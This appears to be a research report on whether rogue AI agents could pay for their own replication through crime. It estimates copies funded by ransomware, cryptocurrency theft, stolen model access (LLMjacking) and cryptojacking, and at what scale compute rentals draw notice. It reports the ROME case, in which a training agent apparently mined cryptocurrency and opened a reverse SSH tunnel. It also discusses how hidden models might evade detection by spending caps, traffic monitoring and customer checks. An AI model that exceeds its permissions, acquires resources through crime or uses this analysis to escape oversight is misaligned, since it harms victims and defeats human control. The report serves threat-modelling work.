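US investigators and private companies began freezing the coins within minutes. Two weeks later, they had frozen more than $2.7 billion, and a court had allowed the government to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it, according to the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). By November 23, more than $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a court action to take permanent possession of $1.1 billion.

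Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites the tracing company Elliptic, which found $2.85 billion frozen and another $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the theft. Subtracting both from $6.36 billion leaves about $1.16 billion that the thieves could have spent or passed on in the first three and a half weeks.

| Part of the Binance theft | Amount | Copies for a year, API | Copies for a year, rented, ideal | Copies for a year, rented, half speed |
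|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything taken | $6.36 billion | 48,000 | 1 million | 450,000 |
| Everything except frozen funds | $3.51 billion | 26,000 | 560,000 | 250,000 |
| Funds no longer frozen or in linked wallets | $1.16 billion | 8,700 | 180,000 | 82,000 |

The last row is still too high. A researcher quoted in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) says that launderers pay the group a lump sum or a percentage for its stolen coins. The group therefore receives less than it steals, though the size of the launderers' cut is unknown. The group may manage to spend some of the $2.35 billion later.

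Smaller thefts may attract a weaker response, so a thief could keep a larger share of them. The Binance case shows that a theft large enough to pay for a million copies gives investigators the strongest reason to act quickly.

### Rivals and better defence

A newcomer would have to take its 1 or 5 percent from victims whom other criminals are already pursuing, and extra effort can bring in little. Ransomware gangs claimed about 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but total payments fell by 8 percent, so the average attack earned 39 percent less.

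The reason is that more victims refused to pay. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share who paid fell from 63 percent to 29 percent, the lowest on record. If this share applies to the attacks the gangs claimed, the number of paying victims fell by about 31 percent and the average payment rose by about a third. A thousand extra copies making the same demands would probably reduce the income per copy further.

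Cryptocurrency theft has a different problem, because North Korea's hackers take most of the money. Without their share, the 2025 total was about $1.4 billion, and 5 percent of that would pay for 11,000 copies on rented GPUs, compared with 27,000 when their share is included. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's takings at $7.4 billion in 2026, more than in the previous nine years combined.

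The market grew in 2026 only because of the Binance theft, and an AI system could hardly count on a record theft every year. Without that theft, Francis' total would be about $2.4 billion, slightly less than his figure for 2025.

FaceStealer, a fraud scheme that the FBI also attributes to North Korea, is a better guide to steady criminal income. The Associated Press reports that it brought in $400 million over 18 months, or about $267 million a year. That would pay for about 2,000 copies through the API, or 42,000 on rented GPUs in the ideal case and 19,000 at half speed. These figures assume that all the income is spent on computing and that an AI system could match one of the world's most successful criminal groups.

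### Income that the totals leave out

Published totals miss a lot of crime. The FBI relies on complaints, and tracing companies report only what they can establish with great confidence. Marrinan (2026) argues in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that this strict standard avoids false accusations but leaves out many real crimes, so the true scale of cryptocurrency crime is probably much larger than the published figures.

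Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). This is 24 times its figure for thefts and 100 times its figure for ransomware. Laundering volume is a poor measure of income, since it includes the proceeds of many other crimes and some of the money may be counted more than once as it changes hands. But the size of the gap suggests that thefts and ransoms are not the whole market.

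An AI system could also commit several kinds of crime at once. Investment fraud alone cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, by the FBI's count, nearly three times as much as business email fraud. One percent of the losses the FBI recorded is $209 million, enough for about 1,600 copies through the API or 33,000 on rented GPUs in the ideal case. The full $20.9 billion would pay for 3.3 million copies on rented GPUs, or 1.5 million at half speed.

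New kinds of crime could raise these totals. The FBI's latest annual report, the first with a section on AI, recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses from them, or 4 percent of all recorded losses. The average loss was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum, and victims may often not realise that a criminal used AI.

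People using AI took this $893 million from victims, so it is not evidence that an AI system could take as much on its own. It does suggest that last year's markets are an uncertain limit on next year's income. A limit based on the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 would have been too low by more than half in 2026.

### Where reinvestment stops

Criminal income would be most worrying if the copies could spend their surplus on more copies and grow without limit.

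Suppose 100 copies run on rented GPUs in the ideal case, where a copy costs $526 a month. Each earns twice that amount, and all the income goes on the next month's rent. The number of copies then doubles every month:

copies after n months = 100 × 2^n

The number of copies would reach 6,400 after six months, 410,000 after a year and 1.7 billion after two years. By then, the copies would have to earn about $21 trillion a year, a thousand times all the losses the FBI recorded in 2025, so they would run out of money to take long before that point.

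Once the copies earn everything available to them, their number can rise no further than:

largest number of copies = yearly income available ÷ yearly cost per copy

| Income available | Amount a year | Copies at the limit | Month in which they reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of ransomware payments | $41 million | 6,500 | 7 |
| All ransomware payments | $820 million | 130,000 | 11 |
| All losses recorded by the FBI | $20.9 billion | 3.3 million | 16 |

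The limit does not depend on how profitable each copy is at first. If copies earned ten times their cost instead of twice, they would reach the first limit in the second month, but there would still be only 6,500 of them.

An operator who wanted money would run fewer copies. In the first row, about 3,250 copies could collect the whole $41 million at a cost of $20.5 million. The other 3,250 would double the cost and add no income. Running them would make sense only for an AI system that had another use for them, such as research.

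The limits in the table are also optimistic, because they assume that victims' willingness to pay and GPU rents stay the same. If victims became less willing to pay as attacks increased, as they did in 2025, income would shrink while the number of copies grew. Demand from hundreds of thousands of copies would also raise GPU rents, and doubling the rent would halve every limit.

Lower computing costs or new markets would raise the limits. Halving the cost per copy, for example, would allow twice as many copies. Once the population reached the new limit, it could grow only as fast as prices fell or criminal income rose, rather than doubling every month.

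Savings could postpone the limit. The full proceeds of the Binance theft would pay for 100,000 copies for ten years in the ideal case. The $1.16 billion that had left the frozen accounts and linked wallets would pay for them for less than two years, or about ten months at half speed.

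## Stolen access to language models (LLMjacking)

Someone who only wants to run language models can steal access to them and leave the account holder with the bill. The cloud security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. Unlike the Binance thieves, who had to launder their coins before spending them, these thieves can use what they steal directly. One theft that Google described in November 2026 ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours. That would pay for about 8,000 reference agents for eight hours, or fewer than eight for a year.

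The thieves use either a login to a customer's cloud account or the customer's API key, the secret code that identifies whom to bill. Some use this access themselves, and others sell it.

### The first estimates

Sysdig's first figure was over $46,000 a day for a single victim. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, calculated it from the limits on a customer's account. Amazon's cloud initially let a customer process 500,000 tokens a minute with Anthropic's Claude 2, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief who used the full limit in four of Amazon's regions, all day long, would cost the victim:

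500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Brucato calls this the worst case, and nobody had received such a bill. The attackers had sent only test requests to check what the stolen credentials could access.

The same dollar value of stolen access now runs many more agents. At Claude 2's prices, $46,080 a day would have paid for two million tokens a minute, enough for fewer than eight reference agents at about $250 an hour each. With Claude Fable 5.2, the same amount pays for 126 reference agents for a day, mainly because cached tokens are so cheap.

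In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for accounts with access to Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* presented the two figures as a doubling of what victims paid each day, although both were estimates of possible costs.

The traffic that Sysdig recorded came mostly in two bursts, not at the steady rate that a constant $100,000 a day would require. Over several months, attackers usually sent a few hundred requests a day to Amazon's model service. Of more than 85,000 requests in total, 61,000 came within three hours on July 11 and another 15,000 on July 24. The reference agent makes 2,400 calls a day, so the usual traffic would have supported less than half of one agent.

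About 95 percent of the prompts were for role-playing. One user was working on a project at a university in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services because of the war in Ukraine. These users either could not buy access to a chatbot or did not want to pay for it.

In October 2024, Sysdig (2024) published the first figure for charges a victim had actually incurred, describing a theft that cost $30,000 in three hours. At that rate, a full day would have cost $240,000, so the earlier estimates were not an upper limit for every account. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks and has a commercial reason to publish large numbers, but this figure describes an incident rather than an estimate.

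### A million dollars in under eight hours

Two years later, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reported much larger bills, drawing on break-ins that its security business Mandiant investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These are Mandiant's worst cases, so a typical victim may lose far less. Mandiant also sells help with such incidents.

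*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a thief who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night. The thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, and the victim's token costs came to nearly $1 million.

At Fable 5.2's price for the reference agent, that converts to:

$1,000,000 ÷ $15.20 = about 66,000 agent-hours

Spread over eight hours, this is about 8,200 agents. Spread over a year, it is 7.5. The table applies the same price to the earlier figures:

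| Figure | Kind of figure | Agents running during the theft | Time one agent could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,080 in a day (Sysdig, May 2024) | Calculated maximum | 126 | 4 months |
| $100,000 in a day (Sysdig, September 2024) | Calculated maximum | 274 | 9 months |
| $30,000 in three hours (Sysdig, October 2024) | Charges | 660 | 12 weeks |
| $100,000 in a day (Google, November 2026) | Charges | 274 | 9 months |
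| Nearly $1 million in under eight hours (Google, November 2026) | Charges | 8,200 | 7.5 years |

The thief's customers probably got much less than 66,000 agent-hours. At 100 calls an hour, 500,000 calls are 5,000 agent-hours, or about 625 agents running for eight hours. At a million dollars in total, each call cost about $2, compared with $0.15 for the reference agent using Fable 5.2. Long prompts without caching could explain the difference, since the reference agent's calls would cost $1.31 each with Fable 5.2 without caching, and $1.64 with GPT-6 Astra.

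Account limits also make 8,200 agents unlikely. A thief would need about 55 accounts on OpenAI's highest standard tier at once. Running the 625 agents would take about four such accounts, or one account with unusually high limits.

### What resold access costs

Google found that the trade has split between people who break into companies' accounts and people who run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool and resell the stolen access. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it advertises as the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Markovic. Google infers from this gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

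At Fable 5.2's list price, $60 buys about four hours of the reference agent. If the $60 plan really had no limit, an AI system with very little money could afford to run an agent all month, at $0.08 an hour. That is about a ninth of the ideal price on rented GPUs.

But Jet Night could not keep the plan unlimited for customers who run agents nonstop. Each of those agents would use about $11,100 worth of tokens a month, so a thousand would use $11.1 million. To keep them running, Jet Night would need about 11 victims a month, each losing $1 million. It can probably offer the plan only because most subscribers use a small fraction of $11,100 a month.

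The victim's loss is also a poor measure of what the thieves earn. Jet Night would have to sell almost 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. An AI system trying to make money by reselling stolen tokens would therefore gain little compared with what the victim lost, but one using the tokens to run more copies could get their full value.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a more expensive seller, a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. At those discounts, running the reference agent on Fable 5.2 would cost $6.08 to $9.12 an hour. A buyer could legally run the agent on Claude Opus 5.5 for the higher of these prices.

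Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. In December 2025 and January 2026, the company's decoys, fake AI servers set up to attract attackers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or about 972 a day. These were attempts, and no real company lost money in them. The total also overstates the number of attacks linked to the marketplace, because by late January a separate campaign produced 60 percent of the traffic. Those attackers seemed to be looking for a way into companies' other systems.

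Some academic evidence supports the general finding. *OllamaDrama* (2026) set up its own decoy and also found that attackers used up the decoy's computing power, for example by making the model generate text endlessly. Sysdig's more recent description of an industrialised black market (Morin, 2026, *LLMjacking*) adds little independent support, because its main evidence is the operation that Pillar had already described.

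Low prices do not prove that a seller uses stolen keys, because access can also come from free allowances. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API, 93 percent of them created in 2026. One project used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to write code. No customer receives a million-dollar bill from these projects, but most of the AI services forbid such use.

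Buyers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims by unofficial sellers. It attributes demand for these sellers partly to cost and partly to restrictions that keep researchers in countries such as China from buying access to the leading models directly. A cheap plan that secretly supplies a weaker model could be worth very little to an AI system that needs a frontier model to do its work.

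### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Legal action against resellers has had mixed results. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used stolen customer keys to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Some users generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

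Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the network as made up of creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and sold access, and users who paid for different levels of service. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that one of the services had more than 3,500 users and that the thefts might amount to millions of dollars. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm either figure.

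The court issued a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Members then blamed one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. To avoid interfering with a possible criminal case, it dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

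Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of the group to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), reports the seizure but no final judgment. As far as is known, the case disrupted the service and exposed several members, but nobody has shown that any of them paid for the stolen tokens. Jet Night has appeared since then, which suggests that the case did not deter other sellers for long.

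### Bursts and lasting use

Stolen access is most useful for work that many copies can do separately in a few hours. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 search smart contracts for flaws, for example, the tokens cost nearly as much as the model earned in simulation. A million dollars' worth of stolen tokens would cover about 820,000 contracts at $1.22 each, although there may not be that many worth examining.

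A crime that would barely cover its costs at list prices can therefore become worthwhile when the tokens are free. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, warning of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

Keeping a population of copies running is much harder, because the thieves need new victims as the old ones cut them off. A reference agent uses about $365 worth of tokens a day with Fable 5.2, so:

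average number of agents = new victims per day × loss per victim ÷ $365

| Loss per victim | Agents that one new victim a day would support | Victims a year needed for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 82 | 4,400 |
| $100,000 | 274 | 1,330 |
| $1 million | 2,740 | 133 |

A thousand agents would need to steal $1 million worth of model access from a new victim every two or three days. The 100,000 instances in the Rogue Replication scenario would need about 36 such victims a day. Thefts on that scale would cost $13.3 billion a year, more than 16 times what ransomware gangs collected in 2025, and would be very hard to overlook.

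The same theft would pay for more running time on a cheaper model. A million dollars would run 93 reference agents for a year on DeepSeek V4 Pro, if the stolen account could buy access to that model. But the copies would lose the main advantage of stealing API access, which is being able to use a closed frontier model without having its weights.

A copy that loses its account can continue on a new one, because the agent's software keeps the history of its work. Processing that history again with Fable 5.2 costs $1.55, the same as after a lapsed cache. Because an interruption costs so little, the number of copies depends mainly on how quickly the thieves find new accounts.

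A login to a victim's whole cloud account could be more valuable than an API key, because some thieves also use such accounts to start GPUs. At $57.68 an hour per server, $1 million would rent two servers with eight B200s each for almost a year. In the ideal case, the two servers would run about 160 copies of Kimi K2.6, compared with 7.5 reference agents on Fable 5.2. The Kimi copies would be much weaker, and the servers would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

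### How long the access lasts

The largest published theft took less than eight hours, and the $30,000 theft took three hours. A thief who ran up $100,000 a day in charges would need ten days to reach $1 million. Sysdig recorded months of light traffic, which suggests that access can last longer if thieves use little of it. However, Sysdig was studying those attackers, and an ordinary victim might have stopped them sooner.

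The published cases also include only thefts that somebody discovered. A small theft from a company with a large AI bill could continue for months without appearing in any report. The published cases may therefore make stolen access look shorter-lived and more expensive than it usually is.

A resale service can outlast the keys it uses. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Markovic reports that they probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. The service resumed when it had other keys. An agent that depended on it would have stopped during each outage, but would not have had to find the next victim itself.

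### How victims notice and who pays

An unexpectedly high bill is the clearest sign of a large theft. A company cannot detect stolen API use from the load on its own computers, because the model runs on the provider's hardware. Morin therefore advises security teams as well as finance departments to investigate unexpected spending on AI.

According to Sugue, the victims in several of Mandiant's cases had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used, so any use was suspicious. Google recommends treating such activity as a critical incident.

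It also recommends spending caps. An enforced cap of $10,000 a month would limit a thief to about 660 agent-hours with Fable 5.2, slightly less than one agent running all month. A cap would therefore hinder someone running many copies more than someone who wanted to chat for free. It could also interrupt the customer's own work if their usage grew quickly, which may be why some customers leave their limits high.

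The provider bills the account holder first but may agree to waive some of the charges, so a published bill is the most that the victim could have lost on tokens. If half of the API price covers the cost of serving the model, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI, a provider that waived a $1 million bill would still have spent about $500,000 on computing for the thief.

Brucato notes that a thief who uses up an account's limits can also block the company's legitimate requests. A company whose products depend on that account could therefore notice a large theft within minutes, before anyone looked at the bill.

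Google expects LLMjacking to grow despite these risks. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google thinks criminals will come to prefer it to cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on computers that someone else pays for. LLMjacking can run up a bill in hours that cryptojacking would take much longer to reach, but such a sudden increase also gives the victim a reason to check the account.

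## Cryptocurrency mining on unpaid cloud servers (cryptojacking)

Long before anyone stole access to language models, criminals mined cryptocurrency on cloud computers and left other people with the bill. Court records and police statements give a fairly good picture of how much they made. In 2021, one man mined nearly $1 million with $3.5 million worth of cloud computing that he never paid for. Police accuse another of mining about $2 million on more than a million virtual computers. In the ideal case, $1 million would rent enough GPUs at today's prices to run about 160 copies of Kimi K2.6 for a year, and $2 million would be enough for about 320.

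### Why mining pays only on someone else's bill

Miners of some cryptocurrencies use computers to guess the answers to number puzzles. Whoever finds an answer adds the next batch of transactions to the public record and receives new coins, so a miner's income depends on their share of all the guesses. People with cheap electricity and efficient machines keep joining until the income barely covers their costs. Renting computers from a cloud company costs much more than running those machines, because the rent also covers the building, the staff and the company's profit.

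Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) estimates the size of the gap. Sysdig attributed just over $8,100 of mined cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, a criminal group that breaks into cloud systems, and put the cost to the victims at more than $430,000:

$430,000 ÷ $8,100 = about $53 charged for each $1 mined

A customer who paid for the servers would lose 98 cents of every dollar spent, but a thief pays nothing and keeps the whole $8,100. The loss figure comes from a single group and changes with the price of the coins and the kind of computer. Lang (2023) adds in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* that the full damage done by such groups cannot be known.

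An AI system that mined cryptocurrency to pay for more copies of itself would waste most of the stolen computing. At TeamTNT's ratio of computing used to coins mined, it would take $806 of stolen computing to pay for one agent-hour with Claude Fable 5.2, or $38 to pay for one on rented GPUs. If the stolen machines could run the model themselves, an agent-hour would use only $0.72 of computing. Mining does have the advantage of producing coins automatically, without a client who has to accept the work.

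### Charles Parks and his unpaid accounts

Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, opened cloud accounts under various names and companies, rather than breaking into other people's, and mined cryptocurrency on them without paying. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* reports that he used more than $3.5 million of computing to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. The scheme lasted from January to August 2021, so he used about $14,000 of computing a day.

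DCD, a news site about data centers, reports that one provider lost $2.5 million and the other lost more than $969,000. It infers from the locations of the providers' headquarters that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft.

Parks needed the providers' approval to use so much computing. He told one that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but no such company existed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he tricked the providers into raising his service levels and letting him pay later. Prosecutors said he repeatedly asked for machines with GPUs and started tens of thousands of them.

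The providers noticed the unpaid balances and suspicious usage while he was still mining, but he deflected their questions. The Record reports that he had five accounts at one company. Prosecutors said he twice began using a new account within a day of a suspension for non-payment and fraud.

Parks boasted in a 2022 video that he had spent ten days creating a "crypto script" and did not work for the rest of the year. He was arrested in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining ended, and pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, with restitution to be decided later.

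Parks used about $3.50 of computing for each $1 he mined, a fifteenth as much as TeamTNT. This is probably partly because he mined Ether, which could be mined efficiently on GPUs and was valuable in 2021. Ethereum, the network behind Ether, stopped using miners in September 2022, so nobody can mine Ether anymore.

### The arrests in Ukraine

The second case involved other people's accounts. Police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv, Ukraine, on January 9, 2024, according to a Europol announcement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). Investigators believe he mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency.

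The Record reports that, according to Ukrainian police, he used password-guessing software from 2021 to get into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies. Police say he then ran a mining program on more than a million virtual computers, each a share of a physical server that works like a separate machine.

The number of machines is a poor guide to the amount of computing. Two million dollars spread over a million virtual computers is only $2 each, so many of them were probably small or ran briefly.

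Investigators learned of the case in January 2023, when a cloud provider told Europol about hijacked accounts. Ukrainian police made an arrest a year later, about two years after the mining began, according to OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024). The account holders had been billed by then, but investigators have not published a total.

According to SoS-VO's *Hacker Spins up 1 million Virtual Servers to Illegally Mine Crypto*, the man is charged with unauthorised interference with computer networks. No verdict is public. Vumetric's *Secret multimillion-dollar cryptojacker snared by Ukrainian police* (2024) reports that Ukrainian judicial secrecy protects his identity, which makes the case hard to follow.

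A later Ukrainian case lasted longer. ThaiCERT's *Ukrainian Authorities Arrest Hacker for Hijacking Over 5,000 Hosting Accounts* (2025) describes a man who had allegedly been active since 2018 and caused $4.5 million in damage, an average of no more than $900 per account over about seven years. Thefts this small can go unnoticed for much longer than the largest LLMjacking theft did.

The table converts the amounts in these cases into the number of copies of Kimi K2.6 that could run for a year on rented GPUs under ideal conditions. At half speed, the numbers would be less than half as large.

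| Case | Coins mined | Copies the coins would pay for | Computing taken or damage | Copies the same amount of rent would run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT | $8,100 | 1.3 | $430,000 | 68 |
| Parks | nearly $1 million | 160 | $3.5 million | 550 |
| Ukraine, arrest in 2024 | about $2 million | 320 | no published figure | unknown |
| Ukraine, arrest in 2025 | no published figure | unknown | $4.5 million | 710 |

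The last column assumes that the thieves could have taken B200 servers instead of whatever machines they used.

### An AI agent that mined during training

In at least one reported case, an AI agent started mining without instructions from a person. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

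Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their own records. The suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it. The developers concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network through which an outside computer can send commands in. The tasks neither asked for nor required mining or a tunnel.

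The developers did not report how many coins the agent mined, how many GPUs it used or who would have received the coins. They also did not describe the agent buying anything. It used hardware they had already provided, so the incident is not an example of an AI system finding and paying for its own computing.

The motive is unclear too. Oramas (2026) writes in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The developers describe the behaviour more vaguely, as an "instrumental side effect" of using tools during reinforcement learning, and quote no reasoning by the model about money.

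It is uncertain which model did the mining, because the developers describe the incident in a section on preparing training data, which they produced with several language models. A later social media statement, attributed to Alibaba, gave a much milder account, in which the team had asked a model to investigate unusual processor use on a server and the model simulated a miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. According to the statement, this all happened inside an isolated test environment, whereas the paper describes behaviour outside the intended limits.

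If the milder account is right, the agent misunderstood a security exercise and was not trying to get money. Either way, the firewall detected it from its network traffic. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training.

A hidden language model might be harder to detect from its network traffic than a cryptocurrency miner. Miners usually have to contact a mining pool, a service that combines many machines' guesses and divides the coins, and security software can look for that traffic. An agent that browses websites and calls ordinary online services produces traffic that is less distinctive, although its GPU use and the resulting bill would still be visible.

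### Why a large model cannot spread out like a miner

Mining suits scattered computers because each one can make its guesses alone. The machines exchange very little data, and if one disappears, the operator loses only that machine's income. Criminals still mine on hijacked computers. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that uses fake download sites for popular utilities to infect people's computers and mine on their GPUs. The company has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March.

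Kimi K2.6 needs about 600 GB for its weights alone. The weights would fill 25 machines with one 24 GB gaming GPU each, and the copies' caches would need additional memory. Each machine would hold a few of the model's layers and send its results to the next, so each token would pass through every machine.

Suppose each step between machines took 50 milliseconds over the internet. The delay for one token would then be:

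25 × 0.05 seconds = 1.25 seconds

At that speed, a copy would need more than 62 hours to write the 180,000 tokens that the reference agent writes in one hour. The machines could avoid wasting computing power by working on other copies' tokens during the delays, but every copy would still be very slow.

A model scattered across 25 machines would also be fragile. If each machine had a 5 percent chance of going offline on a given day, all 25 would stay online all day only 28 percent of the time. A mining operation with the same losses would earn about 5 percent less. Spare machines with duplicate weights could keep the model running, but the operator would have to hijack more computers.

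Cloud accounts avoid most of these problems, because providers rent out servers whose GPUs are already connected. Someone who repeated Parks' scheme with eight-GPU servers could run a large model as easily as a paying customer. At today's prices, the $3.5 million would pay for about ten such servers for the eight months, enough to run about 830 copies in the ideal case or 370 at half speed.

The hard part would be getting such servers without paying. One costs about $1,384 a day, far more than a small virtual computer. The average damage of $900 per account in the later Ukrainian case would cover less than 16 hours on one server. A thief could move the model to another account whenever a victim noticed, since copying the weights would take about eight minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. But the thief would need a steady supply of accounts allowed to start such large servers, and a provider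 with some available.

The cryptojacking cases are good evidence that people can obtain millions of dollars' worth of computing without paying, sometimes for months or years. They are weaker evidence that anyone could get the hardware a frontier model needs this way, because none of the reported figures shows how many of the machines had several large GPUs linked together.

### Small models on hijacked computers

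A small model could run on scattered machines almost as mining software does. ROME has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, its weights would take up about 15 GB, leaving some room for a cache on a 24 GB gaming GPU. Each infected computer could then run its own copy without needing a fast connection to the others, and losing one computer would not stop the rest.

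Such a copy would be easier to notice than a miner in some ways. It would have to download gigabytes of weights and occupy much of the GPU's memory, which could slow down a game or video program. It would also have to store its history somewhere else, or lose its work when the owner switched the computer off.

The larger problem is that a small model's abilities are limited. ROME solved 57.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but only 24.7 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even the much larger Kimi K2.6 would probably earn very little from freelance projects, and ROME would earn less.

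With no computing bill, however, any income would be profit, and a copy that earned nothing could keep running until someone removed it. Small models could therefore spread further than their earnings would allow on rented GPUs. How far they spread would depend on whether they could break into new machines faster than owners and security companies cleaned them up. The test servers in Air and colleagues' self-copying experiments had no defenders trying to remove the models.

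## The size at which renting compute draws notice

A customer who rents one GPU server and pays on time attracts little attention. A customer who wants enough servers for a thousand copies will probably have to talk to a salesperson, and one who wants enough for ten thousand will have to sign a contract and prove they can pay. But no US rule in force appears to require a cloud company to report a rental to the government solely because of its size. The closest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its threshold is enough hardware for roughly 3,000 reference agents, and it covers only customers from China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

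### What sellers check

US cloud companies have no common standard for checking who their customers are. When the Commerce Department asked about this in 2021, respondents said providers normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

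AI developers may not ask for identification at first either. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to request a selfie and a scan of a passport or driver's license. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that this applies only to a small subset of users, whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned. A customer whom the company never flags may never have to show identification.

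Account limits are a bigger obstacle. One account on OpenAI's highest standard tier can run about 150 reference agents on GPT-6 Astra. Running them nonstop would cost about $109,000 a day, or $40 million a year, and OpenAI would almost certainly notice a customer of that size. A model developer also processes every token that the agents read and write, so it can check the text for misuse. A company that rents out GPUs mostly sees how heavily the customer uses them and how much data goes in and out.

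Cloud companies generally limit how many servers a new account can start, and customers have to ask for more. The cryptojacker Charles Parks used a false story to get more, so his requests drew the providers' attention without revealing what he was doing.

### From one server to a large cluster

The table shows who would probably deal with a buyer at each size, in the ideal case of ten copies of Kimi K2.6 per B200.

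| Copies | B200s | Rent per day | Who would deal with the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | $1,384 | Perhaps nobody, if the provider's sign-up is automatic |
| 1,000 | 100 | $17,300 | Sales staff |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $173,000 | Sales, legal and finance staff |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $1.7 million | Senior managers, lenders and data center planners |
| 1 million | 100,000 | $17 million | The heads of the few companies with enough GPUs |

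Even 64 older GPUs were hard to find during this year's shortage, so a buyer who wanted 100 B200s might have to contact several providers. Each would want to know how long the buyer needed the GPUs and whether the buyer could pay.

At 10,000 copies, the payment itself could draw attention. The prepayment of nearly $15 million on a 12-month contract would normally go through a bank, and banks have to verify their customers' identities.

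Running 100,000 copies would take 10,000 to 22,500 GPUs and about 21 to 48 megawatts of power, so a provider would have to plan ahead. If the provider had to build a new cluster, its lenders would examine the customer's credit. Many people at several companies would know about the deal long before the first copy ran.

However, providers would have little reason to object to a large order, since it brings them revenue. An order for a thousand GPUs looks much the same whether the customer plans to serve a chatbot or run its own agents. If a buyer had a plausible business and enough money, a provider could know it well without anyone asking what the copies were doing.

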